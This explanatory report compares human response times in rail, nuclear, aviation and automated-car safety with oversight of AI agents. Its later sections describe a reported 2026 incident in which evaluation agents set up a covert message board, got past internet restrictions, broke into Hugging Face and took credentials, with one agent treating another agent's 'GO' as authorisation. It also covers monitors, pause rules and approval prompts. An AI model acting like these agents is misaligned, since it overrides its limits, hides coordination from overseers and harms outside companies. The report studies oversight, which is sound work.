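A vigilance device is still useful when the train itself is supervised. If a driver collapses under ETCS, the system will keep the train within every limit, but the train may run on for many miles as long as the route ahead is clear, much as the Helios aircraft flew on. A vigilance device stops the train so that someone can reach the driver and find out what is wrong. It also works on lines with no signalling equipment to supervise the train, and on trams, whose drivers rely on what they can see ahead.

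Attention monitors are meant to detect drowsy drivers that a vigilance device misses. Typically, a camera tracks the driver's eyelids, gaze and head position, and an alarm sounds if the eyes close for too long or the driver looks away. The monitor does not have to wait for a timer to run out. If the Sandilands driver's eyes closed during those 49 seconds, a monitor might have woken him before the curve.

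Between 2022 and 2024, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute evaluated driver monitors in a full-size locomotive simulator (Federal Railroad Administration, 2026). It did so because products designed for cars may not suit locomotive engineers, who may have good reason to look at displays, mirrors or paperwork. The Federal Railroad Administration considers the technology promising but thinks it needs further refinement.

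False alerts are one reason for caution. *Review of Driver State Monitoring Technologies*, a review of monitors for road vehicles by the British transport research company TRL, reports continuing concern about how often they occur. Suppose, for illustration, that a monitor gives one false alert per shift and that a driver really loses awareness in one shift out of 200. Drivers would then get about 200 false alerts for each real one, and might learn to ignore them. If every alert also stopped the train, the railway would probably switch the monitor off. An alarm in the cab, followed by automatic braking only if the driver does not recover, is easier to tolerate.

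A camera also cannot detect whether a driver with open eyes is mistaken about where the tram is, which may have been part of what went wrong at Sandilands. Automatic speed control would slow the tram in either case. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch recommended equipment that slows trams approaching dangerous places too fast, and research into reliable attention monitors, which would be introduced if they proved effective. Stewart (2020), writing for Britain's rail regulator, ORR, recorded the recommendation on attention monitoring as implemented at Croydon. ORR has since reported that every British tram network has either fitted equipment to control speed and detect inattention or set a timetable for doing so.

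## Reaction times in safety assessments: reactors, the 737 MAX and automated cars

ETCS can allow a train driver only four seconds to react because the train brakes automatically if the driver takes longer. When safety depends on the person, the designer has to show that the person will respond correctly in time. Nuclear regulators have rules for deciding when a designer may rely on a person. Boeing relied on 737 MAX pilots to respond immediately to a fault, but its tests left out most of the warnings that would accompany the fault. Under United Nations rules, an automated car signals its driver to take over and stops if the driver does not.

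### Thirty minutes without relying on an operator

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects a nuclear plant to cope with a fault for about 30 minutes without help from its operators. Under ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, safety systems should start automatically if a fault needs a response sooner than that. Operators may still act during the 30 minutes, for example by starting a safety system before the automatic signal does. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

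The 30 minutes is a design rule that was not derived from measurements of operators. ONR bases it on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they are stressed and face many alarms before they understand the situation. The rule therefore gives operators time to think and protects the plant from mistakes they might make in the meantime.

WENRA, an association of western European nuclear regulators, starts the clock at the event that causes the fault, while ONR starts it when the plant alerts the operators. If the alert comes five minutes after the fault, ONR's version requires the plant to cope without operator action for 35 minutes. The International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, where someone has to travel to the equipment.

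ONR accepts a faster response where the task is simple enough, and gives the example of a crane driver who is already controlling the load. Few things can go wrong, the driver can easily recognise them, and the right response is always to stop the crane. A train driver responding to a Sifa light is in a similar position.

Engineers in the United States use the standard ANSI/ANS-58.8. The original edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), set minimum response times for deciding whether a designer could leave an action to operators or had to automate it. *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions*, a conference paper, describes the criteria as simple timing rules with conservative margins, meant for early design. The current edition, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual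 Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how a plant should validate and track the response times it relies on.

### Switching a reactor's cooling water by hand

NRC's *Item B-17* describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took up the question in 1978, when some plants needed operators to act quickly after a pipe break. If a pipe breaks in a pressurised water reactor, pumps replace the lost cooling water from a large tank. Before the tank runs out, the pumps have to start drawing on the water that has collected at the bottom of the reactor building, so that it can circulate again. At some plants, operators made this switch by hand. The time they had depended on the size of the break:

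time until the tank is empty = usable water ÷ rate at which the pumps draw it

Suppose the tank holds 1,200 cubic metres of usable water. After a large break, the pumps draw 50 cubic metres a minute and empty it in 24 minutes. After a small break, they draw 10 cubic metres a minute and empty it in two hours. Suppose also that the plant alerts the operators after one minute, they need five minutes to carry out the switch, and the valves then take two minutes to move. The table applies ONR's method to both cases.

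| Minutes after the break | Large break | Small break |
|---|---|---|
| Plant alerts the operators | 1 | 1 |
| Designer may start to count on them | 31 | 31 |
| Operators complete the switch | 36 | 36 |
| Latest time to complete it | 22 | 118 |
| **Margin** | **−14** | **82** |

The designer can leave the switch to operators for the small break, but has to automate it or provide more water for the large one. Without automation, the tank would have to last 38 minutes, which takes 1,900 cubic metres of water, nearly 60 percent more than it holds.

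ONR does not restart the 30 minutes each time operators receive new information. After the small break, a second alarm might sound when 200 cubic metres remain, 20 minutes before the tank is empty. The valves need two of those minutes and the operators need five to act, which leaves 13 to notice the alarm and decide. That may be enough, since the operators will have been managing the break for well over an hour, but the company running the plant still has to show that it is.

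### A successful test does not make an action reliable

Operators in a simulator might need far less than 30 minutes to work out what to do. Suppose a crew takes eight minutes to diagnose the large break and five to make the switch. It finishes 14 minutes after the break, eight minutes before the deadline.

The NRC explains why this would not be enough in NUREG-1852, its guidance on actions that operators take outside the control room after a fire. The guidance calls an action feasible if people can complete it in the time available, and reliable only if different crews can do so dependably under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible, but not that it is reliable.

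To show that an action is reliable, a plant needs to allow extra time for delays that a demonstration leaves out. In a real fire, operators may encounter smoke, a locked door or a stiff valve wheel. They may have to put on protective clothing or come from the far side of the plant. They also differ in strength and in how they think under pressure, and they need time to recover from a first mistake. In 2004, the NRC brought together a panel of experts to estimate how much time such problems would add.

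The same reasoning applies to the cooling water. If a slower crew took twice as long on both steps, it would finish 27 minutes after the break, five minutes too late. The plant could rely on operators only if it had good evidence that crews are never that slow.

The NRC needed this guidance because many plants had been relying on operators instead of fire barriers. After a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 damaged cables to both a safety system and its backup, new rules required plants to separate such cables with distance or fire barriers. A barrier works without anyone having to notice the fire, but in the early 1990s a widely used barrier material turned out not to last as long in a fire as it should. Instead of replacing it, some plants planned, without the NRC's approval, to send operators to work the equipment by hand. The NRC told the industry in 2002 that this broke the rules,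 though it still allows such actions in some cases.

### Why a reactor shuts itself down

A reactor trip, which stops the nuclear chain reaction, is automatic. Some faults can raise a reactor's power dangerously within seconds, before an operator could read the instruments. The correct response is also the same for many different faults, so equipment can carry it out without a diagnosis. An unnecessary trip interrupts electricity production and causes some wear on the plant, but this is usually minor compared with a damaged core.

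In a pressurised water reactor, electromagnets hold the control rods above the core. When the protection system cuts power to the electromagnets, the rods fall in and absorb the neutrons that keep the reaction going. A power failure also releases the rods, so the reactor shuts down by default, much as a train's air brakes engage when they lose pressure.

After a trip, the reactor is still dangerous because radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power, which is why the plant needs the tank of cooling water. But this is much less heat than before the trip, and it falls steadily, so the automatic trip also gives operators more time for the decisions that need judgement.

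### How Boeing came to rely on its pilots

Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. When a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a single false reading could set it off.

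Boeing therefore had to assess what an unwanted activation would do. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing rated the hazard "major", the second lowest of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". It reasoned that pilots would see the trim wheel turning or feel the force on the controls, then correct the problem immediately. Indonesia's accident investigators gave the assumed response time as three seconds. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume an immediate response, and Boeing made the same assumption for all its models.

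The rating determined how dependable the equipment had to be. Under US rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out a system that one faulty sensor could activate. By assuming that pilots would respond quickly, Boeing could justify equipment that relied on them to do so.

Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement, not the fault that would cause it. A false sensor reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one clear symptom to recognise. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and had pilots assess it again in a simulator, but left the rating unchanged.

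Some evidence also suggested that pilots might be slower. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. A designer planning for the slowest plausible response would have had to take this seriously, even though one slow response does not show how most pilots would perform.

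### What the crews faced

A faulty sensor set off MCAS on three flights, two of which crashed.

| Flight | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several activations, then switched off the electric trim | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 activations in six minutes, the last few only partly | Crashed, killing 189 |
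| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered two activations, switched off the electric trim, then apparently switched it on again | Crashed, killing 157 |

On all three flights, the stick shaker had been vibrating since take-off and the instruments disagreed. MCAS activated only once the flaps were up, and its first activation lasted nine or ten seconds each time. The pilots could have stopped it at any moment with the trim switches on their control wheels, so apparently no crew did so within three seconds. The Ethiopian captain first responded about 12 seconds after the activation began, and corrected only part of the movement.

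The symptoms also differed from those Boeing had expected. It had assumed pilots would treat continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes switching off the electric trim. But MCAS stopped whenever a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later if the false reading persisted. A crew could therefore correct the problem repeatedly without realising that it had a single cause. The crew that landed safely worked this out only after several activations.

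Knowing the procedure was also not enough to prevent a crash. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered new instructions telling pilots to switch off the electric trim and leave it off. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew switched it off, but by then the stabiliser was already holding the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief uses of the electric trim about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the crew had turned it back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

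The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots. It recommended that the FAA require manufacturers to consider this for all large aircraft, and that the FAA develop ways to test assumptions about pilots' responses. It also wanted cockpit systems to show pilots which action matters most. Such a system might have helped the Helios pilots, who apparently mistook the cabin altitude horn for a take-off warning.

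Boeing's redesign relies less on pilots responding quickly. According to Shepardson (2019), MCAS now compares both sensors and cannot operate if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. The sensors differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, so this check alone should have kept MCAS from activating. After activating once, MCAS cannot activate again until the problem has been completely resolved.

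### How long an automated car waits for its driver

Some cars can drive themselves on motorways while the driver does something else. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h. When the system reaches its limits, for example at roadworks or in bad weather, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. Any film playing on the car's built-in screens must stop at that moment.

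| Time since the demand began | What the car does if the driver does not respond |
|---|---|
| 0 | Asks the driver to take over and keeps driving |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent |
| 10 s at the earliest | Turns on its hazard lights and begins to stop |

The car should normally brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. If it holds its speed for the first ten seconds, it covers the following distances.

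| Speed | During the 10 seconds | While braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 170 m | 35 m | 200 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 160 m | 520 m |

If the car knows in advance that it will have to hand over, as at a motorway exit, it must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop on its own before that point. At 130 km/h, it must ask at least half a kilometre before the exit. It cannot plan ahead for an unexpected obstacle, so it must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent. After a severe failure, it may begin to stop without waiting ten seconds.

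Pilots of the original 737 MAX had to act to prevent a crash, whereas this car is supposed to stay safe even if the driver never responds. Stopping still carries a risk. Some systems can move the car to the hard shoulder, but others stop it in its own lane, where another driver may run into it.

The car must also check that the driver is able to respond, by looking for at least two signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it does not find them, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could therefore travel for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, before the car begins to stop. The comparable wait on British main-line trains is 65 seconds, but the car meanwhile continues to steer and brake for traffic, while a train without speed supervision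 does not respond to signals.

### Hands return before understanding does

Ten seconds is much longer than most drivers take, though a minority take far longer than the rest. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers, measuring takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In a meta-analysis it cites of 520 cases, drivers took 2.72 seconds on average, with study averages ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

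Traffic and the driver's previous activity both affect how long a driver takes to respond. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers who had no other task took 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 in heavy traffic. Li and colleagues found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.3 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. A driver two standard deviations slower than average would need about eight of the ten seconds.

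A driver can also have both hands on the wheel without understanding the situation. According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers take to get physically ready changes little between situations, possibly because the movement is mostly a reflex. Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf tested 79 people in a driving simulator for *Is take-over time all that matters?* (2016). Those who had been reading or watching a video put their hands back on the wheel as quickly as those who had been watching the road, but then strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane.

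The extra 9 centimetres would rarely cause a collision by itself, because a car of ordinary width has roughly 90 centimetres to spare on each side in a motorway lane. It matters more as a sign that the drivers were not yet fully in control, which could be a much bigger problem if they also had to avoid something. TRL's *Other activities during conditional automation* (2021), a review of earlier research, similarly found that drivers respond quickly but need time to readjust, and may drift out of their lane in the first few seconds.

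*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* reports another simulator experiment, in which 30 people took over the car in 18 situations. They reacted after 3.1 seconds on average, and poor visibility, the gap to the car in front and that car's acceleration made no significant difference. But the time they then needed to control the car depended on the gap and on what the car in front was doing. A safety assessment that measured only reaction time would have treated all 18 situations as equally demanding. Similarly, a quick click on an AI agent's approval prompt doesn't show that the person has understood the action.

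Regulation 157 partly accounts for this. If a driver responds to a transition demand just by taking hold of the wheel, the car must confirm that the driver is attentive before handing over control, for example by checking that they are looking mainly at the road ahead. This check should catch a driver who grabs the wheel while looking at a phone, but it cannot show whether a driver who is looking at the road has noticed a motorcycle in the next lane.

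Liang and colleagues found that results improve when drivers get more time than they need, but worsen if the request to take over comes far too early, partly because drivers may take it for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long each driver will need and add a buffer. A driver who has been reading in heavy traffic would then get an earlier request than one who has been watching an empty road. The drivers whose times are hardest to predict probably include the slowest, so the car would still have to be able to stop by itself.

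## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and its 30-minute response rule

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it expects staff who receive a severe alert about one of its AI systems to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Britain's nuclear regulator also gives plant operators about 30 minutes to think after a fault, but the plant has to protect itself in the meantime, whereas an AI agent can keep acting while OpenAI's staff decide.

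OpenAI adopted the rule after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test in a closed environment and left out some of the safeguards it gives customers, to measure the models' full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some agents kept trying to solve these and eventually searched other companies' computers for the answers.

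### Signs and responses from May to July

The first signs came two months before the break-in. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in training left a note on 12 May in Artifactory, an internal service that supplies agents with software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents then began using Artifactory as a message board. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using it this way and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board.

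OpenAI had another chance on 27 June, when a security tool flagged scanning inside the company's research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

| Time (UTC) | Sign or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 4 July, late | Heavy agent activity causes an Artifactory outage | – |
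| 5 July, 19:50 | Responders find unusual activity during the recovery | OpenAI opens a security case and rebuilds the service |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | – |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives agents confidential data | – |
| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's production systems | – |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator access to several groups of servers | – |
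| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action against Hugging Face | Hugging Face has cut off network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert | OpenAI investigates |
| 19 July, 17:37 | – | OpenAI begins stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI-based system that flagged the attack by connecting separate signals, though it connected them late. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of the company's fuller account, reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack but that nobody gave them the higher priority they warranted. Much of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging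 Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of its role almost by accident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials they had found, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced because of the break-in. Hugging Face had stopped the agents nearly six days before OpenAI's alert of 19 July.

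### One action every 22 seconds

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to a passage quoted by Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first took place at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last just under 108 hours later:

17,600 actions ÷ 108 hours ≈ 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds

The daily totals that noze gives show how much the pace varied.

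| Day | Actions | Average per hour | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 | 21 s |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | 76 s |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | 11 s |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | 22 s |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | 45 s |

If a person needed four minutes to review each action, as in the earlier example of 40 agents and a queue, reviewing every action would take 11 people on duty around the clock at the average rate of actions. At the rate on 11 July, it would have taken 22.

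Those reviewers would also have struggled to tell which actions mattered. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, in passages reposted by skybrian, says that most actions went nowhere and that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful path. Hugging Face sorted the actions into about 6,280 groups, which four people could have reviewed at the same four minutes per group. But it did so afterwards, when it already knew there had been an attack.

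OpenAI's post *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly argues that when a model works on a task for hours, days or weeks, checking each action may not reveal the overall aim of the run. OpenAI therefore began monitoring whole runs as well.

Hugging Face also needed hours to understand the attack, even with AI agents analysing the log, a task that usually takes days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face advises others to have such a model ready in advance, because a company that discovers this problem during an attack loses time it may need to stop the attack.

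### Three minutes or five days

Some steps were too quick for a person to interrupt. At 04:35 on 11 July, the agents uploaded a file to Hugging Face, and three minutes later they obtained confidential data from one of its servers. Another 26 minutes later, credentials from that data were on the message board for other agents to use. That evening, the agents installed a control program on Hugging Face's servers to check for new commands every five seconds.

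But the whole campaign took days, so people had several chances to keep the harm from getting worse. The next table shows how long each company had to prevent four harms. OpenAI's time starts when the agents regained internet access, and Hugging Face's starts with the upload at 04:35.

| Harm to prevent | When it happened | Time OpenAI had | Time Hugging Face had |
|---|---|---|---|
| First leak of confidential data | 11 July, 04:38 | 3 days 4 h | 3 min |
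| First command on production systems | 11 July, 16:07 | 3 days 16 h | 11 h 32 min |
| Administrator access to several groups of servers | 11 July, 22:43 | 3 days 22 h | 18 h |
| Copying of private source code | 13 July, 00:50 | 5 days | 44 h |

A Hugging Face responder who needed two hours would have been far too late to stop the first leak, but could have prevented everything else in the table. OpenAI measures the third harm a little differently, saying the agents went from running code on one server to administrative and host-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. In Hugging Face's timeline, the most important step came less than seven hours after the first command.

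The renewed internet access was harder to prevent because the first sign most people would have looked for was the access itself. But OpenAI's records include three failed attempts, at 12:56 on 6 July, to reach outside addresses. If anyone had treated these as a warning, OpenAI would have had about 35 hours to close the route. Failed attempts are common and usually harmless, so a person might reasonably have ignored them, but blocking the route in advance would not have depended on anyone noticing them.

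The number of actions is also a poor measure of the damage, because much of the harm came in jumps rather than steadily. According to noze, one stolen credential gave the agents administrator access across several groups of servers, because someone had mistakenly given the account too many permissions. Stopping the agents a minute before they used that credential would have prevented far more harm than stopping them a minute after.

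At least one agent recognised that the task did not cover attacking an outside company and paused before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A person could have stopped it during that pause, but no person was part of the exchange.

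### Thirty minutes to notify and thirty to decide

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the automated monitoring that starts its new procedure. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.

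| Step | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Notify staff of concerning activity | When the monitoring surfaces it | 30 minutes, as a goal |
| Establish that a severe alert is a false positive, or else pause the activity | When staff are paged | 30 minutes |
| End an evaluation automatically if nobody answers (planned) | When staff are paged | "A short period" |

Staff can also end an experiment as soon as they receive the page. None of the clocks starts when the agent acts, so the full response time is longer than 30 minutes:

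response time = time until monitoring surfaces the activity + up to 30 minutes to notify + up to 30 minutes to decide + time for the pause to take effect

Severe alerts may well reach staff much sooner than the 30-minute goal, but a plan for the slowest response has to allow for the full hour, plus the unknown time before and after it. Agents would take about 160 actions in that hour at the July incident's average pace, and about 320 at the pace of 11 July.

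The rule helps most when staff are unsure. On 27 June the run continued because the on-call staff did not think it had to stop. Under the new rule, staff must pause a run after a severe alert unless they can conclusively show that the alert is false. The rule also helps when several alerts arrive together. If there are five severe alerts and one investigator needs 15 minutes to rule out each, the investigator can clear two in the 30 minutes allowed and has to pause the runs behind the other three. Some of those pauses will probably be unnecessary, but no suspicious run continues past the limit just because its alert is still waiting to be investigated.

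However, the pause still depends on a person. OpenAI expects its teams to act, and in August it was still building the system that would end an evaluation if they did not respond. Until such a system works, an evaluation continues by default when nobody responds, whereas a train with a vigilance device brakes if the driver does not respond. OpenAI says it eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic for severe problems.

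### Applying the rule to the incident

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, so the speed of the response hardly mattered. The responders had found real activity that the agents were not supposed to engage in, so they could not have called the alert a false positive. The new rule would have required a pause if they had treated the alert as severe. But a person or an automated investigator first has to classify an alert as severe, and the staff in June evidently did not. OpenAI is now writing down which behaviours require escalation, including agents communicating with one another without permission.

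OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began with the first data leak, the page would have come before 04:38 on 10 July. Staff who used their full 30 minutes would still have paused the agents at least 23 and a half hours before the leak. However, the agents had regained internet access on 8 July, and the page could have come before or after that.

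That claim is plausible, because the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. It is weaker evidence about the next incident, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation to recognise the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, and a monitor should do well on a case its designers have studied closely. An agent that misbehaved in a new way, or did not write down its intentions, would be a harder test.

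The alert of 19 July gives a more direct comparison because it shows how long a real response took. OpenAI's security tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, about 5 a.m. on a Sunday at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Responders began stopping the runs 5 hours and 34 minutes later, at 17:37. By then, the agents had read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from one of OpenAI's cloud systems at 14:43 and taken full control of an underlying machine at 15:59.

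| Response to the alert of 19 July | Stop begins | Compared with the reading of the secrets |
|---|---|---|
| New rule, with immediate paging | 12:33 | 2 h 10 min before |
| New rule, with 30 minutes to notify | 13:03 | 1 h 40 min before |
| What happened | 17:37 | 2 h 54 min after |

The new rule would therefore have prevented some of the worst harm to OpenAI itself, provided that staff treated the alert as severe and could stop the runs quickly. Stopping them quickly can be difficult. Responders took until 00:55 the next morning to delete an administrator account that an agent had created at 16:48. OpenAI reported shutting down all work with the family of models involved by 23 July, then found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building tools that can find and stop every run of a given kind across the company.

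A faster agent could leave too little time to respond even if everyone followed the rule. In the long-running models post, OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a way past a restriction on outside access, then uploaded its work to GitHub, a website for sharing code. If monitoring had flagged the attempt after five minutes, 55 minutes would have remained before the model got past the restriction. Notification and decision can take 60 minutes, so the decision could have come five minutes too late, even before counting the time the pause needs to take effect. If staff had been paged immediately, 25 minutes would have remained after the decision.

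### What the monitoring covers and what it costs

In March 2026, four months before the incident, OpenAI was already using GPT-5.4 to monitor its internal coding agents, according to AINews. The monitor flagged every problem that employees had reported independently, as well as some they had not. This is a fairly easy test, because employees report only what they happen to notice. By July, OpenAI's monitoring covered most internal use of coding agents and many training runs, but it did not run on the ExploitGym evaluations, so a faster monitor would have made no difference there.

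OpenAI now requires monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI requires monitoring of all tool use, including outside training and testing. External testers have nevertheless found gaps in what OpenAI's monitoring covers.

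The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that a human reviewer caught the most serious attempt at misbehaviour in a test on 28 July. In OpenAI's incident, by contrast, people saw early signs but let the agents continue. However, one success does not show that reviewers would reliably catch such an attempt among thousands of other actions.

Customers' agents now have a version of the same protection. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), monitoring of Astra-class models automatically stops activity that may be unauthorised. People using ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, may then have to review the action before it continues. For software that sends requests directly to OpenAI's models, protection depends on the type of request. OpenAI's developer guide states that the system can stop some requests, can only send an alert about others, and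 does not monitor some at all.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for the extra computing.

False alarms can also disrupt legitimate work. OpenAI warns that the system may slow, pause or stop such work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Stopping a whole training programme is much more disruptive. After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August. Staff deciding whether to pause an expensive run will know how disruptive a pause can be, which is a good reason to settle the rule before an alert arrives.

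## Approval prompts for AI agents and what happens when nobody answers

In July, OpenAI's responders were trying to stop agents that were already running. An approval prompt avoids this problem because the software holds each proposed action until a person approves or rejects it.

In principle, having an agent wait for approval removes the time limit, but the overseer's attention is still limited because they usually have other work to do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), software developers using approval prompts have to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. A developer who spent four minutes on each of 100 prompts would need 6 hours and 40 minutes. At five seconds each, they would take just over eight minutes.

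### How often people approve

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. Users accepted 93 percent of its approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's August figures.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a careful reviewer will approve 97. Users also reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. That rate is not fully comparable with the rate for commands, because rejecting a plan is also a normal way to ask for changes.

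Anthropic gathered more direct evidence in an experiment, hiring 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer, a model that permits or blocks actions.

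| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated reviewer caught 89 percent. Requiring both to approve would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 percent.

Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

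The testers were also not protecting their own code, and Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product. Developers protecting their own code may look more closely, but even if they caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve more than half.

### From approving to interrupting

Many users turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20 percent of them. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

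Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 percent of interruptions). In another 17 percent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The interruption rate is therefore evidence that people are steering the agent, but it doesn't measure how many dangerous actions they catch.

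Experienced users who stop approving actions also have to respond in time again, because the agent no longer waits for them. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, compared with 3 minutes and 20 seconds for the ordinary response in this report's first example, so someone who looks away for a few minutes may return to find the work finished. The longest turns leave more time. The 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

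### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents gradually weakens the abilities that oversight requires. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" (1983), in which an operator gets less practice as the machine does more, yet still has to take over in the rare cases that need the most skill.

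An agent's user also has to get the work done while judging whether each step is safe, and people take shortcuts under this load. In one study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the agents' work. If tired users approve anything that reads smoothly, training may favour confident explanations that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval more likely.

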